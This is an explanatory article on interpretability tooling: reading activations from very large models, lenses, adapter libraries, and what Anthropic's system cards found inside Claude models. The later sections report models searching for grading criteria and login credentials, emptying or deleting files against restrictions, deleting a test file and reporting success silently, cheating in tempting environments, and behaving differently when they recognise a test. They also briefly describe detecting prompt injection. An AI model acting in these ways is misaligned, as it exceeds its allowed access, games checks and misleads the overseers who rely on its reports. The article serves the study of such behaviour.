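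Even if a model's neurons were readable, its residual stream might still contain superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. A model could have no more features than neurons and still store them along directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Conversely, each neuron could represent a single feature while the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is greatest, but not in the neurons, where interference would do too much harm. The sizes in Qwen3-32B make this plausible. According to its published configuration, the model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, and a residual stream of only 5,120 dimensions.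 All 1,638,400 neurons write into that stream, which comes to 320 output vectors per dimension. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, and most probes and steering vectors work there too, so readable neurons would not make those tools unnecessary.

### What 2 to 4 percent amounts to

The same configuration shows how much work would remain if Cammarata's estimate held for the whole model. With two poles per neuron, the model has 3,276,800 poles. Two to 4 percent of them would be about 65,500 to 131,000 poles, and about 229,000 more would have two jobs.

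Most of these are inactive at any moment, so it is more useful to count per token. Nobody has published the relevant share for this exact model, but if it needs about a fifth of its neurons on each token, as the largest Gemma 3 does, that is some 328,000 neurons per token. If the unexplained poles are as active as the others, between 6,600 and 13,100 of them are involved each time. These may be unimportant, but an auditor cannot assume so, because the poles that resist explanation are not a random selection, and one would expect them to include rare or unfamiliar kinds of computation.

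Even if researchers explained every pole, they would only have a list of parts, and a model's behaviour depends on how the parts combine. There are about 54 billion pairs among 328,000 active neurons. In a deliberately silly example from Nanda, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but someone reading them would have no warning of the plan. The list would also leave out attention, which determines what information reaches a neuron. Ordinary software has a similar problem, since a program can behave unexpectedly on an untested input even when every line of its code is readable.

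Small errors in the descriptions make this worse. If each description were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all the descriptions in a chain of 20 neurons would be right only about 36 percent of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. Real networks have parallel paths that can make up for a mistake. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. But this redundancy also means that no short chain is the whole explanation. The neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, so an analyst can interpret them, but there are many.

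Cammarata expects the difficulty to shrink as the work proceeds. He compares a network to a crossword, in which every answer restricts the ones that cross it, and suspects that understanding the whole may be easier than picking out a vague concept like deception from a mass of unlabelled neurons. He calls the strongest version of this hope highly speculative. Researchers could test it straightforwardly by using a map of the neurons to predict what a model will do on a new kind of prompt, and recording the prediction before running the model. Tigges and colleagues have shown that descriptions can predict when a neuron fires, which is much easier than predicting the model's answer.

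## How are activations read from very large and newly released models?

Every test in the dispute over neurons starts from recorded activations. Recording them from a small model like GPT-2 XL takes a few lines of code. Researchers load the model in PyTorch, the framework behind most open models, and attach a hook to a layer. The hook is a function that PyTorch calls with the layer's output each time the layer finishes, and it saves a copy of that output.

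The usual way of reading activations fails for a model with a trillion parameters, which does not fit on one graphics processor (GPU) and would take months to process enough text. Interpretability libraries may also have no code yet for a model released last week. Engineers made progress on both problems in 2025 and 2026.

### Why fast servers get in the way

Companies that serve a model to many users run it on an inference server such as vLLM or SGLang, software designed to maximize the number of tokens the hardware generates per second. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the optimizations that make these servers fast interfere with hooks.

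The server merges requests as they arrive, so a hook receives one long list in which the tokens of unrelated prompts follow each other. On a small model, the hook would receive a block of numbers with a separate row for each prompt. If prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens arrive at the server together, the list has 12 entries. Entry 7 is the second token of the second prompt, but you can't tell that from the activations alone.

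The server also splits long prompts into chunks to keep memory use steady. With 4,096-token chunks, a 10,000-token document takes three passes through the model. If the batch contains only this document, entry 100 of the third pass is token 8,292 of the document.

The weights are a further complication. Goodfire worked with Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and ran each copy on eight GPUs. In this arrangement, called tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of each large weight matrix. For a simple feed-forward layer without offsets, GPU $j$ computes one term of a sum:

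$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} W_2^{(j)}\, \sigma\big(W_1^{(j)} x\big)$$

The GPUs then exchange their terms and add them up. A hook that runs before the addition saves only one of the eight terms, which is useless by itself. After the addition, all eight GPUs hold the same vector, so a hook on each would save eight copies of it.

Finally, many servers use CUDA graphs. A pass through the model consists of many small GPU operations, and the CPU normally has to launch each one. To save launch time, the server records the sequence of operations once and replays it. An ordinary hook is a Python function that runs on the CPU, so it runs during the recording but not during the replays.

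The simplest remedy is to switch the graphs off and accept a slower server. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes sample code for vLLM that does this and saves the last entry of the list on each pass. This works for one short prompt. With several prompts in the batch, the last entry would belong to whichever prompt came last, and each pass would overwrite the previous pass's file.

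### Three billion activations overnight

Tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train an SAE on a small model, but Goodfire expected to need billions for Kimi K2 Thinking because a larger model represents more concepts and finer distinctions. The company settled on 3 billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia, and a single layer.

The engineers made the job easier by reading activations only from text that already existed. A server processes a prompt all at once (prefill) but generates an answer one token at a time (decode), which is much slower per token. Because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, the model can generate its answers beforehand and process them later as prompts, with the same activations apart from small numerical differences. The engineers could also do without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode.

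They modified a copy of SGLang to capture the residual stream just after the feed-forward layer adds its output. By then the GPUs have combined their partial results, so the complete vector is available without extra code to assemble it.

If the model sent each vector directly from the GPU to the main processor, it would have to stop and wait for the transfer. The pipeline therefore first copies the vector to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and the model carries on. It also queues a short record with the copy's location, information about the tokens the vector came from, and a signal that shows when the copy is complete. A separate thread on the main processor waits for the signal and then transfers the data to pinned memory, a part of main memory that the GPU can write to at high speed because the operating system may not move it. Another thread compresses the data and writes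 it to disk.

This last thread also works out which activation belongs to which token. It cuts the merged list into requests and then calculates each token's place in its document:

$$\text{position} = \text{entry in the list} - \text{entries before this request} + \text{tokens in earlier chunks}$$

If 500 entries from other requests come first and the document's earlier chunks contained 8,192 tokens, entry 600 is token $600 - 500 + 8{,}192 = 8{,}292$. The thread labels each slice with its document and position so that later programs can join the pieces. SGLang's field for sequence lengths needs care because it has different meanings in prefill and decode. An indexing mistake would be hard to spot because the activations would look normal, but researchers would label the resulting features with the wrong words.

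Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. With ten nodes, the whole job takes

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9}{10 \times 14{,}000} \approx 21{,}400 \text{ seconds} \approx 6 \text{ hours}$$

One node would need two and a half days. At 100 tokens per second, the company's example of naive throughput, the job would take 347 days, slightly less than the "over a year" stated in its post. That rate is a low baseline, however. The company also estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would take close to a week, which makes the pipeline roughly 25 to 30 times faster.

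The compressed activations take up about 33 TB, or 11,000 bytes per token. According to its published configuration, Kimi K2 Thinking has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers would take up 14,336 bytes, so compression would have saved about a quarter. If every layer compressed equally well, storing all of them would take $61 \times 33$ TB, or about 2,000 TB. Each node would also have to move about 12 GB of uncompressed data per second instead of 0.2 GB. This is a serious obstacle to building attribution graphs for such a model, since they need a transcoder at every layer. One alternative is to train the transcoders while the model runs and discard the activations immediately.

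Stored activations also need shuffling, because an SAE trained on them in their original order can learn patterns that come only from the order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how this became difficult with 100 TB of data. At first, every job read the entire dataset to pick out its share, which eventually took days. In the replacement, each job reads only part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up one hundredth of the final order. They still need to be shuffled together, but this shuffle is 100 times smaller than the original. If a job can hold 100 GB in memory, two passes can shuffle up to 10 TB and three up to 1,000 TB, so the Kimi data would need three.

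Goodfire trained its SAE and used the features to steer the model, even in the middle of its written reasoning. The post shows examples of both but gives no reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much of the layer's activations the SAE captures.

### Reading activations while the model writes

An SAE can be trained on activations collected from finished text, but a monitor meant to stop a harmful answer partway through needs activations during decoding, when servers rely most on CUDA graphs.

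Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, solve this by turning the hook into a GPU operation. The server records this operation as part of the graph, so each replay also copies the chosen activation into a buffer on the GPU, which a separate process empties. In their tests, this slowed the model by 0.4 to 6.8 percent on large batches of stored prompts and by an average of 6 percent under moderate live traffic. If activations pile up faster than the connection to main memory can carry them, the operator must either pause the model or drop some requests from the recording.

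Reading activations can also change what the model computes. GPUs often combine several operations and keep the intermediate results at high precision. A hook between those operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result to memory, sometimes at lower precision. Yu and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model. Hooks on the residual stream and the feed-forward layer left the output bit-for-bit identical, but at 16-bit precision, hooks on the queries and keys changed it slightly.

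Attention weights cannot be recorded directly from servers that use methods such as FlashAttention, which process the weights in small blocks and never store the full table. Attribution graphs depend on these weights, so building them requires either slower attention code or a way to recompute the weights.

vLLM Hook, a plug-in from IBM, recomputes them. It saves the queries and keys of selected attention heads and calculates the weights afterwards. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, explain how a developer sets this up with a configuration file. Their example, for an IBM Granite model with 8 billion parameters, names 41 heads between layers 6 and 19 and asks only for the query of the last token. From these the plug-in computes how much attention goes to the developer's instructions rather than to the user's text. A low score may indicate a prompt injection, in which someone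 hides instructions of their own in the text that the model reads. The developer has to find the relevant heads beforehand, and the file is specific to one model and one task.

The same plug-in can save hidden states (activations in the residual stream) or add a steering vector. Version 1, from November 2026, works with CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues call the slowdown small but don't give a number, and they warn developers that too many hooks can make a server impractical.

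vLLM has also had a built-in way to save hidden states since version 0.18. It came from a different need. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write each one. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a route for passing them along. As Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the developers added a dummy draft model that simply stores what it receives. The amounts are large even for a single request. For a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the file is 268 MB.

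This built-in route saves only the prompt's activations, not those of the answer. It also covers fewer places in the model. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by the developers of the GPU-based hook, counts 37 saved tensors per request for vLLM on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, against about 438 captures per pass for the hook. According to vLLM's documentation page *extract hidden states*, the saved output of the last layer does not include the final normalisation, so someone who wants to apply the unembedding matrix has to normalise it first.

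vLLM-Lens, which Alan Cooney developed and the UK government hosts in its code repository, reads and steers the residual stream during both prompt and answer. For each pass it looks up where each request begins in the merged list and applies an operation only to the request that asked for it. One user can therefore run a probe while another steers the same copy of the model. Steering has to happen on every GPU that shares a layer, because it changes the computation, but saving takes place on only one of them.

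The developers tested the plug-in by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older model from Meta, and saving one layer's activations for all tokens. The plug-in was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers, the library that contains the standard code for most open models. It was also 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, two interpretability libraries. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM when vLLM saved no activations. The developers ran these tests on the cluster they had tuned the plug-in for, and an upcoming version of nnsight matched its speed on one GPU, so the advantage over nnsight may not last.

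They also timed three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations, with models of very different sizes:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Gemma used about 4 GPU-minutes and Kimi-K2.5 about 71, an eighteenfold increase for 37 times as many parameters. A research group with access to 16 suitable GPUs can therefore test probes on a trillion-parameter model in minutes. The plug-in reaches only the residual stream, which is enough for most probes, lenses and steering vectors, but anyone training a transcoder would have to add their own hooks to the feed-forward layers.

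### Why trained lenses stopped at 20 billion parameters

Access to activations doesn't help much if the tool that interprets them takes too much compute to train. One example is the tuned lens, which uses a learned matrix to translate each layer's activations into words. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) states that trained lenses had not been applied to larger models, although it also cites Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), who reached 32 billion parameters at about the same time.

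Size is one reason. A lens for a residual stream of $d$ numbers needs a matrix of $d \times d$. In Llama 3.3 70B, $d$ is 8,192, so one lens has 67 million parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues wanted to read attention and feed-forward layers as well as the residual stream, with six lenses in each of the 80 layers and two more besides. These 482 lenses would have had 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model. Their system, OmniLens, restricts each matrix to a small correction of the identity matrix:

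$$W_l = I + \frac{c}{r} B_l A_l$$

$A_l$ has $r$ rows of $d$ numbers, $B_l$ has $d$ rows of $r$ numbers, and $c$ is a fixed constant. With $r = 64$, each lens has about 1.06 million parameters and all 482 together have about 509 million, a reduction of 98.4 percent.

The other reason is the vocabulary. Training compares the lens's word probabilities $Q$ with the model's final probabilities $P$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

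$$D = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. For 2,048 tokens of text, the scores from one lens take up about 1 GB at 32-bit precision. OmniLens therefore calculates the terms for the most probable words, the set $H$, and estimates the rest from $n$ randomly drawn words $t_i$:

$$\hat{D} = \sum_{v \in H} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} + \frac{1 - P_H}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(t_i)}{Q(t_i)}$$

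$P_H$ is the total probability of the words in $H$. If $P_H$ is 0.95, the average over the drawn words gets a weight of 0.05. The estimate is correct on average as long as the program draws the words in proportion to their probability under $P$. On GPT-2 Small, with 256 words in $H$ and 256 drawn words, the method cut peak memory from 16.3 to 8.2 GB, while the average divergence in the first four layers rose only from 1.02 to 1.06. Ignoring the less likely words saved more memory, but the divergence in those layers rose to 1.63 even with 512 words.

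Pettyjohn and colleagues trained all 482 lenses for the 70-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that the smaller matrices made this possible, while the less resource-intensive training objective mainly allows longer texts and larger batches. They also ran eight training steps on Llama 3.1 405B with 96 GPUs. This shows that the software runs at that size, but eight steps are far too few to produce useful lenses.

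The restricted lens also loses some accuracy. On GPT-2 Small, it agreed with the full-size lens on the most likely next word 70 percent of the time on average, and only 57 percent at the first layer. Still, having lenses everywhere led to a surprising result in an 8-billion-parameter model. Feed-forward outputs looked the least toxic through the lenses, yet changing them reduced toxic output the most. Across six types of location, the ranking by how toxic each looked and the ranking by how much changing it reduced toxic output had a correlation of −0.43. Six is a very small sample, but the result is a good reason not to choose where to steer based only on where a property is easiest to detect.

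### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

A new model's developers usually publish code for the Transformers library, but each team names the model's parts differently. For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama. Analysis code written for one model therefore fails on the other, even where their designs are nearly the same.

TransformerLens, a library that Nanda and Bloom published in 2022, originally let researchers use the same analysis code on different models by having volunteers rewrite each architecture in one common implementation. But each new design took considerable work to add, and support fell behind. The rewritten model could also compute slightly different numbers from the original, in which case researchers were not studying exactly the model that people used.

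nnsight starts from the original code. Researchers describe which activations they want to read or change, and nnsight carries this out while the unmodified model runs. *NNsight and NDIF* also describes a service that executes such requests on shared GPUs, so a researcher doesn't need hardware big enough for the model. This avoids the numerical mismatch but leaves users with each developer's names.

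*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around nnsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. For example, `layers_output[5]` refers to the output of the same layer in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. The library covers more than 50 model variants.

Original code also has a weakness, because its maintainers can change it at any time. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen began to return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of list. Existing analysis code took the first item of the tuple, which had held the activations for all prompts. After the change, the same instruction returned the activations for only the first prompt. These were still valid numbers, so many experiments went wrong without an error message. Dumas says that nnterp's automatic tests caught the change on the first day.

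TransformerLens switched from rewriting models to wrapping them in version 3, released in April 2026. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the need to rewrite models the biggest pain point of earlier versions. The new version runs the original Transformers code and uses an architecture adapter to map each model's parts to standard names. At launch it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, whereas version 2 supported roughly two dozen model families.

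The switch can break older analyses. Earlier versions of TransformerLens adjusted the weights on loading, for example by merging the normalisation's learned scale into the next layer. These adjustments leave the model's predictions unchanged but can change its activations. Version 3 skips them by default, so a probe trained on the old activations could give wrong scores on the new ones. According to the migration guide, users whose work depends on the adjustments should switch on a compatibility mode.

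### What an adapter has to specify

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires whoever adds a model to provide an adapter. The adapter must include basic facts about the model's design, such as the type of normalisation, how the model encodes positions and whether the feed-forward layer has a gate. It must also specify where each standard part is in the original code and how to rearrange the weights into the library's format.

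For Llama and GPT-2, the main entries in the list of parts are:

| Part | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `model.embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` |
| Position information | `model.rotary_emb` | `transformer.wpe` |
| Layers | `model.layers` | `transformer.h` |
| Queries, keys and values | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` | `c_attn`, all in one matrix |
| Attention output | `o_proj` | `c_proj` |
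| Feed-forward input | `gate_proj` and `up_proj` | `c_fc` |
| Feed-forward output | `down_proj` | `c_proj` |
| Final normalisation | `model.norm` | `transformer.ln_f` |
| Unembedding | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

Most of this work is copying names, but mistakes are easier to make with the weights. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads of 128 numbers each but only 8 key heads, because several query heads share a key head. Its key matrix therefore has 1,024 rows, which the adapter should split into 8 groups of 128. If the author enters 32 heads by mistake, the matrix splits into 32 groups of 32 without an error, and each group contains only a quarter of a real head. Under the specification, authors should therefore check the shapes of the weights after loading a small version of the model.

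Someone writing an adapter for a model that closely resembles Llama, such as Mistral or OLMo, can reuse most of an existing one. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, needs a different component in place of the feed-forward layer. Other designs may need components that the library doesn't have yet.

Since so much of the work is routine, Larson is developing a tool in which Claude writes the first draft of an adapter from the architecture's name. He hopes to automate the whole process eventually. That could shorten the wait for new models considerably, but it makes the tests more important, because a language model might write a plausible adapter with one wrong entry and a busy reviewer might miss the error.

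### What "supported" means

When a library lists a model as supported, users can at least expect it to load and pass some tests. nnterp checks that activations have the right shape, that attention weights sum to one, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping layers does not let information flow backwards from later tokens. Dumas calls these sanity checks and warns that subtle errors can get through. For example, changing an activation that the library has misnamed will still change the output.

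TransformerLens compares each wrapped model's outputs with those of the original. This comparison would have exposed many errors in the old rewritten models, but it is less informative for a wrapper, which runs mostly the original code and can produce the right output even if a hook is in the wrong place.

A library may also support only part of a model. nnterp can read attention weights only with a slower version of attention, and when Dumas published it, this did not yet work for OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models. It also could not read the router scores in mixture-of-experts models. Larson describes TransformerLens's support for state-space and hybrid models, which replace some or all attention layers, as rough and in need of more work. Loading a model across several GPUs was also still being worked out at launch, so a model with a supported architecture could still be too big to load.

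A researcher who needs more certainty can repeat an experiment with a known outcome. In the Dallas example, copying the activation for "Oakland" into the right place should change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the answer changes at a plausible layer and copying has no effect at an unrelated token, the names probably refer to the right parts. This takes a few minutes on a small version of the model and tests the adapter the way the researcher will use it.

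## Who can look inside a deployed model, and what have they found?

The Dallas experiment is easy if you have the model's weights, but most people who use a leading commercial model don't have them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November. Customers can use these models only through an API, a service that receives requests over the internet and returns the model's output. Even Alibaba, whose open-weight Qwen models appear in many of the experiments above, did not release the weights of its new Qwen4-Max.

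### What each party can see

Customers of a closed model do not receive its activations. They send text or images and get text back. Some APIs also return a summary of the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which come from the last step of the computation.

The probabilities do carry traces of the last activation. Suppose an API returned the logits of the whole vocabulary for $N$ prompts. Side by side, they form a matrix

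$$Z = W_U X$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and each column of $X$ is the final vector for one prompt. However large the vocabulary, $Z$ has at most $d$ independent columns, so a customer with enough prompts could work out the width of the residual stream. She could also factor $Z$ to recover the final vectors, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates, because $W_U X = (W_U R^{-1})(R X)$ for any invertible matrix $R$. She would still learn nothing about the layers in between, including the one where "Dallas" leads to "Texas". An API that returns only a few probabilities gives away much less.

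Customers can still learn a lot from behaviour. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out, peralice tested it in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls the results very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. They suggest that telling Fable 5.2 about the test changes what it does. But one would need the model's activations to tell whether it had already represented the situation as a test when nobody told it.

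Someone with an open-weight model can read and change any activation, but usually lacks the training data, the intermediate versions of the model and other users' conversations. The developer has all of these. An outside evaluator's access depends on the agreement with the developer. It may be the same access customers will get, a few weeks before release, or it may include activations.

| Party | Output | Read activations | Change activations | Training history |
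|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a closed model | Text, sometimes a few probabilities | No | No | No |
| Outside evaluator | Text, often before release | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| User of an open-weight model | Everything | Yes | Yes | Only what the developer publishes |
| Developer | Everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What an open model can stand in for

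Researchers without access to a closed model usually study an open one instead. Open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones, so when a skill first appears in a closed model, there may be no open model with that skill to study for some time. Even when an open model later matches the closed one's benchmark score, the two can use different mechanisms. For example, if asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, both might give "Austin" a probability of 90 percent, one by first identifying the state as Texas and the other by recalling a memorised phrase.

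Methods carry over from one model to another much better than findings do. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated the Jacobian lens on Claude, and its readings for open models are available on the website Neuronpedia. Work on open models can also show that something is possible. If a single vector strongly affects refusals in several open models, it is reasonable to look for one in Claude. But the original vectors can't be reused in Claude, because their coordinates have no meaning in another model. Studying Qwen also can't show whether Claude's activations represented a particular conversation as a test.

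### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic has included interpretability results in its system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic used steering, vectors for emotions and character traits, and an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe a single token's activation in ordinary sentences. This saves a lot of labelling, but a verbalizer may invent details. Anthropic considers its descriptions solid evidence only when the same concept recurs, especially across several tokens.

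The most extensive application was a search through transcripts from the later stages of training, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. Anthropic chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. It flagged a transcript $T$ if a feature's highest activation exceeded a threshold:

$$\max_{t \in T} z_i(t) > q_i$$

Here $z_i(t)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $q_i$ is the 99th percentile in a comparison set. When there are many features, even a strict threshold flags many ordinary transcripts. With 100 independent features, about 63 percent would exceed at least one threshold, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. A pipeline built on Claude therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying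 groups.

In one episode, the model searched the file system for the criteria by which its work would be scored, while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame became active as it considered doing this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. A person could have noticed either behaviour by reading the transcript, but the features helped to find these transcripts among all the others and gave some indication of how the model represented its own actions.

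Anthropic also studied sessions in which earlier versions of the model took reckless steps to finish a task for Anthropic staff. In one, the model searched for login credentials it had not received. Features for security risks and unsafe code became active, and the verbalizer described an attempt to extract secrets. Neither tool gave clear evidence that the model represented the search as wrong rather than risky.

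Steering the model by strengthening its feature for unsafe and risky code strongly suppressed its search for credentials, and the model often refused explicitly. An alarming feature may therefore help inhibit a bad action, and its presence during such an action does not mean that it caused the action.

A second steering experiment used real transcripts that Anthropic cut off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. Adding vectors for calm emotions like "peaceful" made the model more likely to take the destructive action, while vectors for frustration or paranoia made it less likely. The calm vectors also made the model stop to deliberate less often, and Anthropic tentatively attributes the increase in destructive actions to this. These effects would be hard to guess from the vectors' names, which is a good reason to test features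 before relying on their labels.

These findings all came from early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the final version may behave differently. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, a team had 24 hours to assess the model before staff could use it as an agent. The team ran about 12 kinds of assessment and found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Interpretability tools alone cannot prevent such surprises, because they can only read activations from situations that someone has put the model in.

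### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview* quotes the card's estimate that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be being tested. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the model's replies and written reasoning treated the user as a real person, but the verbalizer's output described an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric".

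To find out how much this affected the results, Anthropic built vectors from pairs of similar prompts. In one set, for example, an agent recognised that it was in a test in one prompt of each pair but not in the other. Anthropic then subtracted the vectors at every layer:

$$\tilde{x}_l = x_l - 0.1\, c\, v_l$$

Here $v_l$ is the difference in activations at layer $l$, and $c$ is a scaling factor for the whole model. Anthropic set $c$ so that a strength of 1 matches the average length of an activation in the middle layer. If that length were 50, the strength of 0.1 would correspond to a shift of 5. A strength of 0.1 was roughly the highest that left the model's answers coherent. For comparison, Anthropic also steered with vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

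When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview to weaken its representation of being in a test, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with users seeking help with something harmful. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The original test results were therefore somewhat too favourable, but the model's good behaviour did not collapse under steering. This is reassuring only to the extent that the steering vectors captured most of the representation, which is hard to verify.

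Anthropic also reports rare training episodes in which the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader but the model's own text did not. In one, the model had to make failing tests pass without modifying any test files. It deleted one of the files and reported success without saying so. For about 10 percent of the tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading, including the risk of a penalty for the deletion.

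The SAE showed no feature for graders. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer in this case because the concept came up so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. But the task's instructions stated where most of the reward would come from, so the verbalizer may partly have been describing information from the prompt. Anthropic did not test whether the grader-related activations influenced the model's behavior, so the episode shows only that the activations differed from the text.

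Models have since come to recognise tests more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

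The system card for Mythos 5.2 also has a figure based on the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The earlier 29 percent is not comparable, because it only required the model to consider that it might be in a test.

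cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint seems justified. The 43 percent might consist mostly of cases in which the model behaved better than it otherwise would have, or mostly of choices that have no bearing on safety. The subtraction experiment on Mythos Preview was designed to tell such possibilities apart, while a judge's opinion that a reading and a choice are connected cannot replace an intervention.

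### The words a model is ready to use

In July 2026 Anthropic published the study behind the Jacobian lens, which reads activations as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed the lens from 1,000 prompts and used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models. Each row of the matrix $W_U J_l$ is a direction $u_i$ for one vocabulary entry. They call the set of all sums of a few such directions the J-space:

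$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i u_i, \qquad c_i \geq 0, \quad |S| \leq k$$

The limit $k$ on the number of words is necessary because the vocabulary has more entries than the activation has dimensions. Without the limit, many different combinations of words could produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, and they vary it.

When researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They compare this with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and speech. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

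The lens's readings can contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Sonnet 4.5 only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" along the way. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that the output did not make explicit. Sometimes it showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before. Results from Mythos Preview, obtained with a different method, also suggested that recognising a test can improve a model's conduct.

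Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to exploit the biases of the models that scored its answers. These results are encouraging, but the experimenters knew what kind of misbehaviour to expect. An auditor who didn't know would have to decide which of the many words the lens returns for each token and layer deserve attention. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

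The OpenAI and Google DeepMind studies described earlier tested interpretability methods, whereas Anthropic's system cards use such methods to assess a particular model around its release.

### Why written reasoning is a weaker window

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning without a dictionary or a probe, so it seems the obvious thing to monitor. It is also part of the computation, because the model's later tokens depend on its earlier ones. In the Mythos Preview transcripts, deliberation in the written reasoning generally made destructive actions less likely.

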